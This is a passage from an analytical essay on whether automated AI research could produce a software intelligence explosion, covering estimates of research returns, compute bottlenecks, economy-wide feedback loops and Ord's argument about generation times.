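Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the language-model range excludes values below 1. Even that range corresponds to anything from six months to eight years. The range for reinforcement learning, Ho and Whitfill's third field, is 0.38 to 2.71. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the chess study's wider findings as inconclusive evidence that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth in software.

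#### What could bias the estimates

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models rely on residual connections, an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the research behind these models. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding academic research to data from AI companies would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly. Their measure of software progress is also weak, because they had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that progress was steady.

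A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, and some software improvements work well only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older AI systems with and without certain innovations. The study accounted for an almost 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If computing power had stayed fixed, researchers would have gained much less from the same ideas. Estimates of r from this period are therefore too high for a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips.

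Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better tools for AI agents. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones, though one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of ordinary ones could.

#### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Tadepalli builds a model around this last problem. In Jones's equation, enough first-year students can always match a famous AI researcher. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes AI's capability (the share of tasks it can do) from its efficiency (the work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power). An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, AI spreads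 the same computing power over more tasks.

Each requirement has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year by the continuous growth rate of research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives an r of 1.07. The 0.92 combines four estimates that range from 0.09 to 1.17, so using only one of them would put r between 0.1 and 1.4, depending on the estimate.

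For capability, he combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting r is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49% of draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The draws are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

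The capability figure may be unreliable because it assumes that the task length AI can handle with 80% success grows as fast as the length it can handle with 50% success, as it did on METR's original tasks. OpenAI's data on its own research gave a doubling time of very roughly 19 months at 80% success. Using that doubling time, Tadepalli's formula gives an r of about 0.8 for capability, which does not meet the requirement. Low reliability on long tasks could therefore hold back the feedback loop if researchers need work they can trust without checking.

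### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

If computing power for experiments is the scarce input, millions of extra AI researchers will mostly wait for chips.

Ho and Whitfill illustrate the problem with data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85, and software efficiency at 1.1. They estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of research costs and use that share as its weight in research output. The combined research input then grew at 1.15 a year, and dividing software efficiency growth by this rate gives an r of 0.96. But if computing power stays fixed and only the AI workforce grows, the only input that increases is labour, which has a weight of one third, so the effective r falls to about 0.32.

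The same correction divides their other estimates by three, so even the central figure for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. But the result is sensitive to the weight given to labour. With the 55% weight in Greenblatt's model, the figure is 1.04.

Those calculations assume that research labour can substitute fairly easily for the computing power used in experiments. If it can't, there is a limit to how fast progress can go. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a standard formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is about 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

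A maximum speed rules out a hyperbola but still allows a burst of very fast progress. Suppose research effort jumps to the 30-fold limit and β is 1. Efficiency then rises 30-fold in about six months, compared with 22 months at the old pace. By then ideas are 30 times as hard to find, so the percentage growth rate has fallen back to its level before the jump, and it keeps falling.

#### The size of a useful experiment

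The main reply to the compute objection is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs grow together, so it hardly matters how poorly one substitutes for the other, and the feedback exponent returns to 1 + λ − β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* makes a similar argument about time. Algorithmic improvements have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so they could keep making them faster.

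This reply works only if experiments stay the same size. Suppose a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the largest training run, and developers use every efficiency gain to train a more capable model on the same chips. Each experiment then grows in proportion to the gains, so the number of experiments never rises.

The best available data fit both views. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes. In a second model, which allows for the growing computing demands of experiments near the frontier, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is about 0, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computing power. Whitfill and Wu had only limited data on wages and the computing power used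 for research.

Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, which favours the first model. The ratio of computing power to researchers has also changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming an obvious hard limit. But this argument is weaker if only near-frontier experiments count, because the largest training runs have grown as well. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, supports the bottleneck view. Its advantage is large at high training compute and relatively small at low training compute, so small experiments could have undervalued it.

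Ho and Whitfill think experiments would help more than further analysis of historical data. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they discover. The most informative tests would need enough computing power for a frontier training run, so few organisations could carry them out.

### Several research sectors and the wider economy

AI could also automate hardware research, and the gains could pay for more machines. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) studies both possibilities. Tadepalli describes its model as one in which research sectors help each other and AI is one sector in an economy-wide feedback loop. Chan and colleagues explain that the paper's conditions for explosive growth are conditions for a finite-time singularity in automated research labour, economic output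 and other quantities.

A two-sector example shows why the connections between sectors matter. Suppose that AI labour equals software efficiency multiplied by hardware efficiency, and that AI does all the research on both. The growth rate of AI labour is then the sum of the two sectors' growth rates. In steady growth, each sector grows at its own r times the growth rate of AI labour, so the two values of r must add up to exactly 1. If they add up to more, growth is hyperbolic. For example, if software and hardware each have an r of 0.6, growth slows when only one of them improves but is hyperbolic when both do.

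The returns to chip research look high, since the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about 5. Their measure of research effort includes equipment as well as people, so r would be lower if AI supplied only the labour. The hardware loop is also slow because new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years.

#### The loop through output and investment

Higher output pays for more machines, which raise output again and can also do more research. This loop is weaker the more the economy relies on inputs that investment cannot multiply, such as land and, before full automation, human workers. If θ is these inputs' share of income, output grows in the long run at 1/θ times the rate of technological progress, which gives the multiple of 20 in Trammell and Korinek's example. If research effort rises in line with output, r only has to exceed θ, instead of 1, for growth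 to become explosive.

With θ at two thirds, roughly labour's traditional share of income, the threshold is 0.67. In a fully automated economy where land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income, it is 0.05. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy corresponds to an r of about 0.32, which is too low for an explosion while people do most of the work but more than enough after full automation. In this simple model, full automation can therefore change growth from exponential to hyperbolic even if the returns to research don't improve.

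Kendiukhov's equations for output and AI are an extreme version of this loop, in which no fixed input limits output and ideas never get harder to find. If ideas did get harder to find, the equations would still produce a singularity, because any positive r is enough when θ is 0. Removing the singularity would take a large enough fixed input as well.

#### Tasks that only people can do

If a fixed share of research tasks always requires people, people eventually set the pace of research. According to Chan and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle still cause an explosion. The share of work left to people would have to shrink fast enough to keep that work from setting the pace. This condition resembles Tadepalli's capability requirement. Chan and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on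 which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will slow progress.

Two METR researchers reach a similar position after writing *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven other economists. In a note published in July (METR, 2026), they list shortages of data, computing power and experiments among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't consider the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They call the paper's estimates "very loose". They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, which is the relationship that matters most here.

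### The time each step takes

The equations so far assume that feedback is continuous, as if every small improvement in AI immediately improved AI research. But a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord shows that whether a singularity is possible depends on the length of this cycle, called the generation time.

He illustrates this with Solomonoff's 1985 model. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and AI then does the research needed for further doublings. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

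2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years

A singularity, with infinitely many doublings in four years, would require AI to design, manufacture and install new chips in months, then days, then seconds.

Now suppose a new generation of chips can never take less than six months. The first three doublings still take 2, 1 and 0.5 years, but every later one takes 0.5 years. Growth speeds up for three and a half years and then becomes exponential. After ten years, computing speed has doubled 16 times and is about 65,000 times its starting level, compared with 32 times at the original pace.

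#### Bigger steps cannot replace shorter ones

If each generation takes some minimum time, capability remains finite at any given time, even if the improvements grow with each generation. For example, if a system starts at level 1 and each generation adds the square of the current level, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This growth is roughly double exponential, but every value is finite. The solution to the corresponding smooth equation, dA/dt = A² with time measured in generations, becomes infinite after one generation.

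Ord proves that a stepwise process has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Halving the time with each generation is fast enough, but shrinking it as 1/n is not.
- The improvements must add up to an infinite total. They can shrink from one generation to the next, provided that they don't shrink too quickly.

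Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, there is no singularity, even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if generation n adds only 1/n to A.

Ord therefore considers the default outcome of strong feedback to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. In the continuous equations, such growth occurs only in a narrow zone between exponential and hyperbolic growth. With steps of a fixed minimum length, it occurs whenever the improvement per generation rises more than proportionally with the level.

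The doubling time can therefore fall towards zero without a singularity, if each generation brings larger improvements but takes as long as ever.

#### How soon the limit could matter

Chan and colleagues say that frontier training runs can take three months or more. On their hyperbolic curve, software efficiency doubles about every two weeks by month 17. If each generation of models still took three months, it would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last, up from 1.6 times at the start. By the time efficiency had risen a millionfold, it would be doubling every 15 hours.

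AI research also has faster feedback loops. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training reaches a given capability sooner. Ord's examples range from loops that take seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting the software tools around it, to loops that take decades, such as replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if the rest of the system stays the same. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how much AI progress could come from short loops alone.

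Overlapping loops also help justify the continuous equations. If hundreds of small improvements arrive every week, progress is nearly smooth over months, and the individual steps become visible only when growth is much faster.

### Hyperbolas as approximations

Defenders of hyperbolic models can accept all of Ord's mathematics, because they already expect their equations to fail before the singularity. Ord says a hyperbola could be a good model over a limited range, such as the early part of an intelligence explosion.

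Growth could far exceed an exponential even if it stops following the hyperbola early. In Chan and colleagues' example, efficiency rises about 370-fold in the first 17 months, while an exponential with the same starting rate predicts a 14-fold rise. Someone who rejected the hyperbola in favor of the exponential because the hyperbola becomes infinite in month 19 would miss most of the growth before then.

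Whether the approximation lasts that long depends on how efficient software can become and how short the generation time can get. Forethought estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research, which leaves plenty of room for a long acceleration. On these figures, the minimum generation time could stop the acceleration much sooner.

Ord sketches a path that includes both limits. Growth is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, so a hyperbola may fit well. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as the software approaches its ceiling. A hyperbola fitted to the middle of this path would capture the acceleration but mispredict what follows.

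Under this account, whether growth is better described as exponential or hyperbolic depends on the period, and generation times are a better guide to the next change than a longer extrapolation. Growth can keep accelerating if generation times are falling quickly, but if they have stopped falling, further acceleration requires each new generation to improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.
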